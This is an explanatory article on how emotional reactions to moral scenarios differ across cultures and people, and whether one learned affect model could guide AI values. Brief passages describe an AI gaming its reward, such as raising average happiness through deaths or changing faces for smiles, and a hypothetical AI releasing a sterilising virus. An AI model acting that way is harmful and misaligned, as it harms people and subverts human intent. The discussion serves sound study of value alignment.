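# Differences in emotional response to moral scenarios, and whether one learned model of them can serve everyone

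## Emotional reactions, moral scenarios and learned affect models

Moral psychology is the study of how people respond to acts that someone could call right or wrong. Its basic tool is the moral scenario, a short description of such an act or choice. Reading one usually causes an emotional reaction, which researchers measure through self-report, facial expression, bodily signals or brain activity. The reader may also make a moral judgement, a verdict that the act is right, wrong, permissible or required. The emotional reaction and the judgement often agree, but not always, and people differ in both. Since at least 2001, a handful of computer scientists and neuroscientists have proposed that machines should learn from human feelings and use them as a guide to human values. Whether one such machine could serve everyone depends largely on how much people's emotional reactions have in common.

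*Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio, 2021) includes a short recollection of a family dinner. A little girl screamed when a mouse ran across the carpet, and she felt relief when her grandfather stamped on the mouse. The family cleaned up the blood, and by dessert nobody seemed to remember it. A second child at the table, one who kept mice as pets, might have been furious with the grandfather. A machine that learned only from the first child would link the act with relief, while one that learned only from the second would link it with anger. More data from the same child would improve the machine's model of her, but it wouldn't teach the machine that another child could react differently.

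### The moral emotions

Psychologists usually count anger, disgust, guilt, shame and compassion among the moral emotions. Anger is a response to someone's wrongdoing. Disgust begins as revulsion at rotten food or dirt and extends to acts people find degrading or impure. Guilt is about something one has done, while shame is about what one is, or looks like, in the eyes of others. Compassion is concern at another's suffering. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose work Gonier and colleagues summarise, considers an emotion more typically moral the less its trigger has to do with the person feeling it. By that standard, the girl's fright at the mouse is barely a moral emotion, while the other child's anger on the mouse's behalf clearly is one.

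Many studies record only valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how energetic or lethargic it is. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, follows the psychologist James Russell in treating an emotion as a blend of the two. These two numbers are easy to collect and compare, but they leave out a lot. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and energetic, so they get nearly the same scores, though an angry person and a frightened one will probably want different things done.

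Appraisal theories of emotion, which Sotala also draws on, hold that a person's feeling about an event follows from how they interpret it, such as who they think caused it, whether it was fair and whom it harms. The same event can therefore bring relief to one child and anger to another. Even events as different as the death of a parent and the birth of a child can both bring sadness, if someone sees each as the loss of something she valued. A machine that gets only a description of the event is missing the person's interpretation, which also helped produce the feeling.

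### The trolley dilemmas

A moral dilemma is a scenario in which every option is morally objectionable in some way. Researchers often use two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path.

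The same number of people die in both cases, yet many people accept the switch and refuse the push. Gonier and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his co-workers in which answers varied in this way with how personal the act was. They also cite Greene's review of brain research, which found that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps in judging outcomes from past experience, tend to see little difference between the two cases. This fits the idea that an emotional response to the push partly explains why people judge the cases differently. It doesn't prove it, because the same damage also makes people more reckless in decisions unrelated to trolley problems.

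If the person on the side track is instead the bystander's own child, the number of people on each track stays the same, but that one bystander's reaction changes completely.

### How to build a learned affect model

A learned affect model is trained on people's emotional reactions to predict the reaction to a new scenario. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, went through most of the steps of building one, using computer-generated pictures instead of moral scenarios. They wanted an interface for people whom illness has left unable to speak or type, but each choice they made has a counterpart, often a harder one, in modeling reactions to moral scenarios.

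The builder first chooses the scenarios. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 450 prompts for pictures and picked 130, spread evenly over fourteen kinds of difficulty. Someone has to choose these kinds, and the choice limits what the model can learn. A moral set with forty trolley problems and nothing about duties to parents would give the model no examples of how people react to those duties.

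Then the builder recruits a training group. Zhang and colleagues had ten people with an average age of 21.5, which is fine for a pilot but very narrow for anything else. Psychologists call the usual form of narrowness WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the societies most research participants come from. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan brought the term into use in 2010, and Sotala cites their work when he asks that any model of human values fit both Western and non-Western people, and both autistic and non-autistic people. WEIRD describes societies, so it doesn't capture differences within them, such as those between autistic and non-autistic people, or between two graduates of the same American university who disagree about the mouse.

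Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment wore a 64-electrode cap for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They looked at a picture, pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", and then immediately rated it again. The team used two seconds of signal, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press to keep hand movement from contaminating it. They also excluded every trial in which the two ratings disagreed. That rule is sensible for pictures, but with moral dilemmas it would discard trials in which people were torn, which is often the honest response.

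The fourth step is to combine the reactions. The easiest method is to average them, which gives a pooled model that makes one prediction per scenario, whoever is reacting. A conditional model also takes in the culture or the individual, so it can make different predictions for different people. Compromises such as partial pooling blend a person's own data with everyone else's. Averaging is also an issue for chat assistants. Their developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training pushes the assistant towards the kind they prefer. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats this human approval as an emotional signal. It argues that optimising for the average preference produces "homogenised affect", a uniform helpful persona that lacks emotional variety, and that the feedback locks in the emotional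 norms of the period when people gave it. The paper is a survey and does not measure these effects.

The next step is fitting the model. Zhang and colleagues' best decoder, which other researchers had already trained on a large body of EEG recordings, told satisfied from unsatisfied trials with about 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But it had a big advantage over a learned affect model because it could use EEG recorded from the person during the trial. A learned affect model must predict how people would react to scenarios that nobody has yet shown them.

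Finally, the builder uses the affect model's output as a reward, a filter or advice. A reward trains another system to produce whatever scores well. A filter lets some outputs through and stops others. Zhang and colleagues built something close to a filter. If the decoder estimated the chance of satisfaction at below one half, a language model rewrote the prompt and the picture generator made a new picture, without either being retrained. Advice leaves the decision to someone else, as with Delphi, a neural network that imitates people's verdicts on everyday ethical questions. Errors in the affect model matter most when it is used as a reward, because training moves the other system towards whatever scores highest, including outputs that score well only because the model is wrong.

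### Who has proposed it, and what anyone has tested

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in a computer graphics magazine, is the oldest of the proposals here. Hibbard rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, arguing that laws are ambiguous and that a superhuman machine would look for loopholes in them like a superhuman lawyer. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced a behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and measures such as health and wealth, and use those predictions as values too.

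Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximises average happiness could raise its score through the deaths of unhappy people. If five people score 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, their average is 7, and removing the last person raises it to 8. He proposed that the machine should care for each person as a mother cares for each of her children, and put its effort where the need is, but he gave no formula for this. In a follow-up paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he expected machines to simulate human social interactions in detail, and so learn to handle conflicts between people and the ambiguities of happiness. He ran no experiment for the 2001 column, and he did not ask there whether a smile means the same thing on every face, although the whole scheme depends on the recogniser.

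Bagheri and co-workers have since tested a small version of the loop, in an experiment reported by Gonier and colleagues. In it, 28 people played a memory game with a robot that read anger, sadness, surprise or happiness from the player's face. The robot then chose whether to echo the player's mood, encourage, distract or console. It earned a reward when the player's expression changed from negative or neutral to positive, or stayed positive. Echoing worked moderately well at keeping cheerful players cheerful. Players showed too few negative emotions for the robot to learn much about them, and the comparison with other systems was weak. The experiment shows that a machine can use a facial expression as its reward, but it provides very little evidence about how good the result is.

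Sotala proposes a definition of human values based on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. In that field, the value of a situation is the reward one can expect to reach from it, so finding a restaurant's door has value before any food arrives. Sotala suggests that the brain stores at least part of this value as feeling. On this account, a human value is a mental representation with a positive or negative feeling attached. The feeling changes with context and spreads to related ideas. For example, someone attacked by a stranger may come to dread the street where it happened.

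Sotala applies this to Haidt's well-known scenario about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, and keep it secret. Most people condemn them at once, then give reasons that the story has already ruled out, such as birth defects. On Sotala's account, the idea of incest already carries a strong negative feeling, and the verdict follows from that feeling.

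He thinks a machine could use this by finding out what a particular person finds rewarding, mapping her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and using the map to rank possible outcomes. As a safeguard, the machine would put its own plans through the same test, so a plan to rewrite her brain, for instance, would fail if it were bad by her present values. The design is a conditional model, with one map per person. He says less about how to merge the maps, since that wasn't his subject, but he raises the possibility that AI systems could find the set of values most people could agree on and then steer the whole world's population towards it. That may trouble readers who worry about one group's values spreading to everyone else.

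None of this has been tested. Sotala says the framework is still too unspecific to make new predictions. He also acknowledges that it would not have predicted that less emotional people lean towards saving the greater number in moral dilemmas.

Gonier and colleagues hold that moral decisions require empathy, so machines need some form of it, and that engineers should look to the brain for the design. Emotional responses are as individual as fingerprints, they write, and no single plan fits everyone. They ask most directly "whose empathy" a machine should have, but don't answer the question. In informal trials, they gave the language model GPT-3 the opening lines of a person's recollection of shooting a rabbit with a blowgun as a child. With a bare opening, the continuation included the line "It was pretty cool that I could shoot a dart and hit something" and went on to plans for a bow and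 arrow set. When the opening mentioned regret and called the child young and naïve, the continuation expressed shame and guilt. GPT-3 seems more likely to have been following the tone of its instructions than showing empathy, and Gonier and colleagues lean towards the view that it reproduces empathy from the statistics of its training text.

The most technical of the proposals is also the most recent. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests adding brain recordings to the human feedback that developers already collect, and calls the method reinforcement learning from human brain. The system would learn to maximise

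J = E[ r(x, y) + α·B(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is the user's request and y the system's answer. The term r is the usual reward, which a model learns from people's ratings. The new term, B, is a single number that researchers derive from activity in brain regions involved in valuing things, and α sets how much it counts. The last term, with weight β, is a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the system. In it, π is the probability that the current system gives to the answer, and π_ref is the probability that the earlier one gave. E is the average over many requests and answers. Since nobody can scan a brain for every possible answer, a second model would often have to predict B. That second model is a learned affect model, or something very close to one.

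Donoso's formula includes the request and the answer but doesn't specify whose brain B represents, so as written it is a pooled model. He calls brain data "distinctively individual" and expects its cost to concentrate collection in richer regions. He still hopes that the recordings give access to "universal mechanisms of human cognition", and that these could offset the cultural biases in text. He also points out that training can use group-level statistics, which tolerate more noise and variability than a device for one user would. That is true, but averaging over a group removes real differences between people along with the noise. His paper is theoretical and demonstrates no algorithm. The nearest experimental support he cites is the picture study by Zhang and colleagues, which had no moral content.

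Work in robotics suggests that one decoder may not work for everyone. Several teams have trained robots using error-related potentials as a reward signal. These are involuntary EEG responses that appear when a person sees something go wrong. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), many of these systems had to recalibrate for each user or keep adapting as they ran. Some of that is probably due to differences in skulls and electrodes rather than values. Still, recognizing a mistake is about as simple as an evaluation gets, so judgments that something is shameful are unlikely to be easier to decode with one model.

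### Splitting a reaction into parts

The argument over one model or many is easier to follow with a way of dividing up any single reaction. Statisticians would write it like this:

reaction = overall mean + group effect + person effect + shared scenario effect + group-by-scenario effect + person-by-scenario effect + noise

or, in symbols,

R = μ + G + P + S + GS + PS + ε

Suppose R is distress on a scale from 0 to 10. The overall mean μ is the average over all people and scenarios. G is how much more or less distress one group reports than others across all scenarios, and P is the same for one person compared with the rest of her group. S is how much more or less distressing a scenario is than the average one. GS is the distress a scenario adds or removes for one group beyond G and S, and PS is the same kind of effect for one person, such as the bystander whose child is on the track. The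 noise ε is the part of a rating that would change if the same person were asked again tomorrow.

As an invented example, if μ is 5 and S is −1 for the switch and +2 for the footbridge, a pooled model trained on a good spread of groups will predict 4 for the switch and 7 for the footbridge. A person whose group reports one point more distress than average (G = +1), and who reports half a point less than her group (P = −0.5), has scores of 4.5 and 7.5. The model's predictions for her are both half a point too low, but they are in the right order. They always will be if G and P are the only differences, because G and P shift every scenario by the same amount.

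Suppose her group also has its own view of these two cases, with GS at +1.5 for the switch and −2 for the footbridge. Her scores become 6 and 5.5, and the order flips. A pooled model ranks two scenarios the wrong way round for someone when the combined difference in their GS and PS terms is opposite in direction to the shared difference in S, and larger. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large these terms are. One model can work well for many people if S is large and the two interaction terms are small, but not if they are as large as S.

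The equation also makes the answer about the machine and the mouse more precise. With data from one child, each scenario yields one number that combines all the terms, and no computation can separate them. Data from a thousand people in one country would let the machine separate P from the rest, but not S from GS, so what looks like shared human feeling might be local. Separating PS from ε requires asking the same person about the same scenario more than once. The immediate second rating in Zhang and colleagues' experiment does this only weakly, because people remember the rating they just gave.

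The equation is a simplification, because people belong to several groups at once and the effects may not simply add together. It also depends on an 8 from one person standing for the same feeling as an 8 from another, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance, which often needs checking.

### Three senses of "generalise"

People who say that a model "generalises" to a new population can mean quite different things by it.

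People who say one model can serve everyone may mean that it ranks scenarios in the right order, for example from least to most upsetting. That is enough for some advice, such as which of two wordings will hurt fewer feelings. Only the interaction terms between person and scenario could change that order from one person to another.

The claim that one model works for everyone may also mean that it predicts the right strength of reaction. This is harder than predicting the right order, and it matters for a filter because a filter has a cut-off. Suppose a filter blocks any text with predicted distress above 5, and the pooled prediction for one text is 4.5. The text passes, but readers in a group that reports one point more distress for every text feel 5.5. The filter fails them even though the model ranks the texts perfectly. The two senses also have different statistics. Zhang and colleagues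 report 81% accuracy for their best decoder, which depends on where the cut-off is. They also report an AUROC of about 88%, which is the chance that a random satisfied trial gets a higher score than a random unsatisfied one, and so depends only on order.

The third meaning is that the model supports the right action, which better prediction alone cannot ensure. A model could predict exactly how horrified everyone would be by the footbridge case without settling whether it is right to push one person to save five. If a machine were rewarded for smiles, changing people's faces might be easier than improving their lives. Gonier and colleagues describe an AI that calculates that humanity has a 60% chance of extinction at its current rate of growth, and that slowing the growth by 40% would avert it. The AI therefore releases a virus that everyone will catch and that sterilises half of them. Many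 people would find this abhorrent, and a good affect model could predict both that reaction and their dread of extinction. Somebody would still have to decide whose abhorrence to count and how much weight to give it against the risk of extinction.

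## The case for one model of shared moral feeling

People who think one model could serve everyone can accept that cultures differ. An Indian who eats with his left hand in a restaurant may well feel ashamed, while an American probably won't. On the universalist view, people everywhere feel shame for the same kinds of reasons, and these two disagree only about whether eating with the left hand is such a reason. If so, a learned model of emotional responses needs information about what an act means to the people involved, but can otherwise treat everyone alike.

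### Problems that every society has

The functional theory of moral emotions holds that each emotion exists because it helped our ancestors with a recurring problem. Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues (2016), in *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures*, start from the fact that people have always depended on others for food, care and protection. People therefore fared better when others gave more weight to their welfare, and several emotions help manage this weighting. Anger pushes others to give more weight to the angry person's welfare when they have given it too little. Guilt keeps people from giving too little weight to someone else's welfare, or leads them to make amends when they have. Shame limits the damage when others learn something that makes them value a person less. Someone who feels only shame about infidelity might therefore commit it and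 hide it, whereas also feeling guilt might stop them.

Selfishness, injury and gossip occur in every society, so the theory predicts these emotions everywhere. *The evolution of shame and its display* reports that shame occurs in every known culture and that its components develop early, even in people born blind.

The theory also makes a prediction about strength. Stealing brings a direct gain, but it costs the thief goodwill if people find out. Leaving aside right and wrong, the theft pays only if

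direct gain > chance of discovery × loss of goodwill

Sznycer and colleagues call the loss "devaluation". Shame much weaker than the likely devaluation will let people ruin their reputations, and much stronger shame will stop them from doing things that would have been worth it. So in any community, what causes the most shame should be what local people would think worst of. That includes being poor or disfigured as well as stealing, so a model of shame would learn a good deal about stigma along with morality.

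### Same reading, same feeling

Appraisal theory explains how the same emotions can produce such different reactions. It splits a reaction into two steps:

a = h_c(x), then R = g(a)

Here x is the event and h_c is the way people in culture c read it. The result, a, is the appraisal, which can include what others will think. The function g turns the appraisal into an emotional reaction R. Universalists hold that only h_c varies between cultures, so anyone who believes that another person has harmed her deliberately and unfairly will tend to be angry, whichever country she lives in.

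Sznycer and colleagues point out that people in every culture may look down on polluting or cowardly acts but disagree about which acts count as polluting or cowardly. For Orthodox Jews, mixing meat and milk is polluting. For an 18th-century European aristocrat, it was cowardly to take a public insult without challenging the insulter to a duel. An observer who knew neither rule would be baffled by the feelings these acts provoke.

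Even differences in which emotion a culture stresses might fit this pattern. *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride*, a systematic review, reports that collectivist cultures emphasize shame and social harmony more, while individualist cultures emphasize guilt and personal responsibility more. A universalist could say that people in collectivist cultures pay more attention to what others will think, and people in individualist cultures to what they have done.

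The advice for model builders is to put the local meaning of the act into the scenario. For example, "He eats with his left hand" becomes "He eats with his left hand, which people here consider unclean." The group-by-scenario effect GS in the equation for splitting up a reaction should then shrink, because groups that seemed to react differently to the same scenario were really reacting to different ones. The builder could learn g from any mixture of people and use it for all of them.

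### Shoes, skin and a burnt meal

A follow-up experiment by Sznycer and colleagues provides data to test this. After exclusions, their online sample included 123 Americans and 81 Indians, who read 24 scenarios in English. Some participants rated how much shame they would feel, from 1 to 7. The others rated how negatively they would view someone else in the same situation, a measure of devaluation.

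| Scenario | Shame, US | Shame, India | Devaluation, US | Devaluation, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping your shoes on in your parents' home | 1.87 | 3.78 | 1.80 | 3.88 |
| Average of eight scenarios chosen as worse in India | 2.14 | 4.01 | 1.81 | 3.72 |
| Telling your brother that his daughter should whiten her skin | 6.27 | 3.15 | 6.37 | 4.20 |
| Leaving most of your property to your son, and less to your daughter | 4.67 | 4.60 | 4.51 | 4.85 |
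| Burning a holiday meal for your extended family | 4.40 | 4.88 | 1.80 | 4.20 |

Indians reported about twice as much shame as Americans at keeping their shoes on, and they also devalued someone else who did it about twice as much. Across the eight scenarios that the researchers expected to be worse in India, the gap between the countries was 1.87 points for shame and 1.91 for devaluation. A model given only the act and the shame ratings would need a separate entry for each country. If devaluation is included, the same rule, that shame is 0.3 points higher than devaluation, works for both countries. It predicts average shame of 2.11 for the Americans and 4.02 for the Indians, both within 0.03 of the actual averages.

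The next two scenarios are harder because Americans felt more shame about the remark on skin than about the will, while Indians felt more shame about the will. A pooled model given only the acts cannot rank them correctly for both countries. But the devaluation ratings follow the same order as shame in each country, so a model that used them would get both orders right.

The burnt meal doesn't fit, because Indians thought much worse of the cook than Americans did, yet the two groups felt nearly the same shame. Americans also devalued people equally for the burnt meal and the shoes (1.80 each) but felt more than twice as much shame about the meal. So devaluation can't be the only appraisal that matters, even within one country. The meal was one of eight scenarios that the researchers expected to work alike in both countries. Across all eight, Indians devalued people more (3.87 against 3.20)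 without feeling more shame (4.44 against 4.53). An appraisal theorist could add another appraisal, such as having let down one's guests, and might well be right. But if researchers can add an appraisal every time a prediction fails, the theory becomes very hard to refute.

The Indian sample was also unusual. The researchers excluded 56 of the 137 Indians they recruited for failing an attention check or a question testing their English. Those who remained were attentive internet users who read English well, and they may have had more in common with Americans than most Indians do.

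### Thirty-seven countries and fifteen villages

In questionnaire studies published in 1994, the psychologists Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott asked nearly 3,000 students in 37 countries to recall a time when they had felt each of seven emotions: joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. The emotions differed strongly in how they felt, how they affected the body and how people expressed them, and these patterns were fairly stable across countries. *The evolution of shame and its display* cites their work to support the claim that shame has the same cognitive basis in every culture. Scherer and Wallbott themselves concluded that much was universal but that there were also important cultural differences, including in what triggers an emotion.

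The studies' method limits what they can show about a learned affect model, because each student started with an emotion and chose an event that fitted it. The studies suggest that shame is much the same experience in different countries, but they can't show whether two students given the same event would both have felt ashamed.

The research on shame and pride starts from the event, which makes it more useful here than studies of facial expressions and trolley problems in many countries, which universalists also like. Sznycer and colleagues first tested 29 scenarios, from theft to poor table manners, in the United States, India and Israel. As in the follow-up, different people rated shame and devaluation, so nobody could match their own answers. The researchers averaged the ratings for each scenario and calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. A correlation of 1 would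 mean that shame rose exactly in line with devaluation, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, did the same for pride and how positively people would view someone, in 16 countries. These were all mass societies in contact through the media, so people might simply have picked up the same attitudes. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues therefore studied small communities, including Amazigh farmers in Morocco and herders in Tuva, in southern Siberia, in two 2018 papers, *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame* and *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*.

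| Emotion and year | Participants | Scenarios | Average correlation with local opinion | Average correlation with foreign opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame, 2016 | 438 in 3 countries | 29 (24 in Israel) | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Pride, 2017 | 1,348 in 16 countries | 25 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Shame, 2018 | 899 in 15 small communities | 12 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Pride, 2018 | 567 in 10 small communities | 10 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

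In all fifteen small communities, the correlation between shame and local opinion was at least 0.69. Communities that were closer together, or had similar languages or religions, didn't agree more than others, which makes it less likely that the agreement spread by contact. The link is also fairly specific to shame, so it doesn't just reflect people feeling bad about bad things. When the researchers repeated the first study with other emotions added, the correlation between shame and devaluation was 0.79 in the United States and 0.82 in India, while for sadness it was only 0.23 and 0.36.

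The results on pride in the small communities give universalists the least support. Pride's correlation with foreign opinion ranged from −0.62 to 0.87, and the average correlation between two communities' pride ratings was just 0.20. Sznycer and colleagues still see "a substantial degree of universality" in the content of pride. That seems generous, since a correlation of 0.29 corresponds to about 8% of the variance. The evidence that pride follows local opinion is stronger, although those correlations also varied widely, from 0.36 to 0.92.

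These correlations also miss most differences between individuals, which cancel out in the group averages being compared. They miss differences in overall strength of feeling too, because they depend only on the order and spacing of the scenarios. The wide range of scenarios also raises the correlations, since almost anyone could rank missing a target in a throwing game against cheating on one's wife at a wedding. Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023) addressed this last problem in *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* by asking Americans and Indians about similarly disgraceful events, and concluded that the shame system is highly precise even then.

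### The statistical case for pooling

There is also a practical argument for one model, and it works even if cultures differ somewhat. Suppose n people from a community rate a scenario, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ. If the builder uses their average as an estimate for the whole community, the expected squared error is σ²/n. An average over many other communities has almost no sampling error, but it misses whatever is distinctive about this one. If communities typically differ from the overall average by τ, the squared error from using the pooled figure is about τ². Pooling is therefore better when

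n < σ²/τ²

Indian shame ratings in the follow-up experiment had a standard deviation of around 1.8. If τ is 0.5, the pooled average is more accurate than the community's own average until the community has about 13 raters. A builder needs that many for every scenario in every community, so a hundred communities and a thousand scenarios would take 1.3 million ratings.

The argument weakens quickly as cultures diverge. In the eight scenarios chosen as worse in India, each country's average shame rating was about 0.9 points from the midpoint between the two. At that distance, about four local raters give a better estimate than the pooled figure. Pooling helps when there are few ratings, so it gives no reason to ignore a community's own ratings once there are enough of them.

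It makes more sense to pool the mapping from appraisal to emotion, if that is the part people share. Each small community in the shame study contributed only 12 pairs of averages, which isn't much to fit a curve to, but the fifteen communities together contributed 180.

### Has the variation gone, or only moved?

One objection is that someone still has to supply the appraisals. Sznycer and colleagues deliberately worded their scenarios in general terms, using "He is lazy" instead of "He fishes only once a week". This was reasonable for testing how shame works, but "lazy" is already an appraisal. Two villages that agree completely about laziness could still disagree about whether a man who fishes once a week is lazy. In everyday use, people will mostly give a model specific facts, such as how often the man fishes.

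The devaluation ratings have a similar problem, because they vary between cultures and the model needs them as input. To predict shame in Tuva, the builder would first have to ask Tuvans how badly they would think of each act, which is about as much work as asking them how ashamed they would be.

Psychologists have had much the same argument about moral reasoning. Elliot Turiel proposed that people everywhere distinguish moral rules from social conventions and personal choices. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, object that some people see abortion as a private decision and others as a moral transgression. People could therefore share all three categories and still disagree about which one abortion belongs in.

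Universalists accept that the inputs differ. Sznycer and colleagues suggest that cultural differences in pride come from what audiences value, which changes the weights on the inputs but not the mechanism. Their later work on shame describes "open parameters" that the local environment sets. On this view, moving the variation into the input is progress because it turns an unexplained difference in feeling into a fact that someone can write down. Local people can read the sentence about left hands and correct it if it's wrong or out of date. The same sentence also helps with scenarios about handing over money or greeting a guest, whereas a shame rating for one restaurant scene covers only that scene.

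Outsiders' ratings can sometimes be useful too. Americans rated all eight of the India scenarios as milder than Indians did, but ranked them in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.86). Sznycer and colleagues suggest that people everywhere can understand concerns about authority, loyalty and purity, and that several of these acts would have counted against Americans a generation or two ago. But the correlation was only 0.44 for the eight scenarios chosen as worse in the United States, which included the remark about skin.

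This reply works as an explanation, but accepting it means giving up the simplest version of one model for everyone. A system that looks up how each culture interprets an act will make different predictions for different cultures, so the whole model is conditional on culture even if the step from appraisal to emotion is the same for everyone. The system also works best when people within a culture agree on how to interpret an act. Most people in a town may agree about shoes indoors, but if half of them think abortion is a private decision and half think it's a grave wrong, a builder who writes either view into the scenario as its local meaning has taken a side.

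## The case for models that vary by culture or person

Some critics of the single model would trace the model builder's trouble over abortion to a mistaken theory of emotion. They think culture helps shape the feelings themselves, as well as the interpretations of events that lead to them. Others would say that people in the same town already differ too much for one prediction to fit them all. Both groups want a model whose predictions vary, but they disagree about whether they should vary by culture or by person.

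### Emotions as something people learn

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs emotions by interpreting a person's current valence and arousal with concepts from past experience. People learn many of these concepts from others, along with the words for them. The same churning stomach can be felt as hunger outside a bakery and as dread in a hospital waiting room. Barrett also holds that no single pattern in the face, body or brain marks every case of anger, since people can be angry while shouting, crying or sitting still.

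If people learn their emotion concepts, societies with different concepts should have partly different emotions. The anthropologist Catherine Lutz described an example from Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll, where the word *fago* covers much of what English divides into compassion, love and sadness. A model trained on English labels could only represent an islander's *fago* as a mixture of those three feelings.

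The social psychologist Batja Mesquita puts more weight on relationships. She contrasts a "MINE" view of emotions, as mental states inside a person, with an "OURS" view, as something that happens between people in a particular situation. Westerners lean towards the MINE view. In a society that prizes self-esteem, shame is a painful state to get over, while elsewhere it can show others that someone knows she has fallen short and wants to stay on good terms with them.

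Constructionists would let the universalists' function g, which turns appraisals into feelings, vary with culture as well:

a = h_c(x), then R = g_c(a)

When groups respond differently to the same scenario, a pooled model averages their responses, and better descriptions of the scenario can't fix this. Suppose a public insult makes most people in one society angry and ready to argue, and most people in another ashamed and ready to leave. A model trained on equal numbers from both will predict moderate anger and moderate shame, which describes hardly anyone in either society.

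The burnt holiday meal in the study by Sznycer and colleagues may be an example, because the relation between devaluation and shame differed between India and the United States, though a missing appraisal would explain the difference just as well. The close link between shame and local opinion in fifteen small communities is harder for constructionists to explain. They can answer that people who depend on their neighbours have reason to develop similar concepts wherever they live. That's plausible, but their theory then allows large differences between cultures without predicting how large they are.

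### Three moral codes

The anthropologist Richard Shweder argues that cultures also differ in what they treat as a moral matter. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) describes the three moral codes he distinguishes. The ethics of autonomy is about harm, rights and justice. The ethics of community is about duty, respect and the obligations of one's role. The ethics of divinity is about purity, and condemns disgusting or degrading acts even if they hurt nobody. Shweder thinks Western societies have narrowed morality to autonomy, while many others use all three codes. If he's right, a model trained only on scenarios about harm will learn little about what offends people elsewhere.

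Shweder and two co-workers compared Americans with people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar. The Indians treated many rules about food, clothing and sex roles as universal obligations, while the Americans considered some of them mere conventions. Turiel and his colleagues objected that the acts meant different things in the two places. For example, people in Bhubaneswar believed that eating fish would stimulate a widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. They therefore saw the act as harmful, so the two cultures might still share a morality based on harm. Haidt and colleagues designed their study to avoid this objection.

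### The flag, the dog and the chicken

They wrote five stories about acts that were offensive but, as told, harmless. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then doesn't because he is busy. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken from the supermarket, then cooks it and eats it.

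Interviewers told these stories to 180 adults, and all except the chicken story to 180 children aged 10 to 12. Philadelphia's school board refused to allow the kissing story in its public schools, so pupils there heard about a boy who makes himself vomit in order to eat more sweets.

The participants lived in three cities: Recife, in Brazil's poor north-east; Porto Alegre, in its richer and more European south; and Philadelphia. In each city, 30 of the adults were university students and 30 were poorer people, such as maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre and passers-by outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia. Half the children went to private schools and half to public schools.

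After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it. The interviewer also described one country where people often did this and another where they never did, and asked whether both customs were fine. Participants who said one of the customs was bad were treating the act as wrong everywhere, and Haidt and colleagues took this as a sign of moral judgement.

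| Adults (average % over five stories) | Someone might be harmed | It would bother me | Someone should stop or punish it | It is wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 40 | 61 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, students | 41 | 50 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 51 | 63 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35 | 44 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 34 | 73 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, students | 28 | 65 | 19 | 14 |

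Students in Philadelphia were bothered slightly more often than poorer adults in Recife, but were only a fifth as likely to call the acts wrong everywhere. The differences in judgement remained when the researchers kept only the cases in which participants were bothered and saw no harm. So Turiel's objection doesn't explain them, unless people sensed harm they didn't mention.

Social class mattered more than the researchers expected. The average share of "wrong everywhere" answers was about 66% for poorer adults and 23% for students, while the city averages were 48% in Recife, 46.5% in Porto Alegre and 38.5% in Philadelphia. A model conditioned only on city would predict similar results for all three, and would be off by 22 points for both class groups in Recife. Haidt has since written that the classes differed much more than the two nations did. Among private-school pupils, however, the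 cities differed widely, with 82% in Recife and 25% in Philadelphia.

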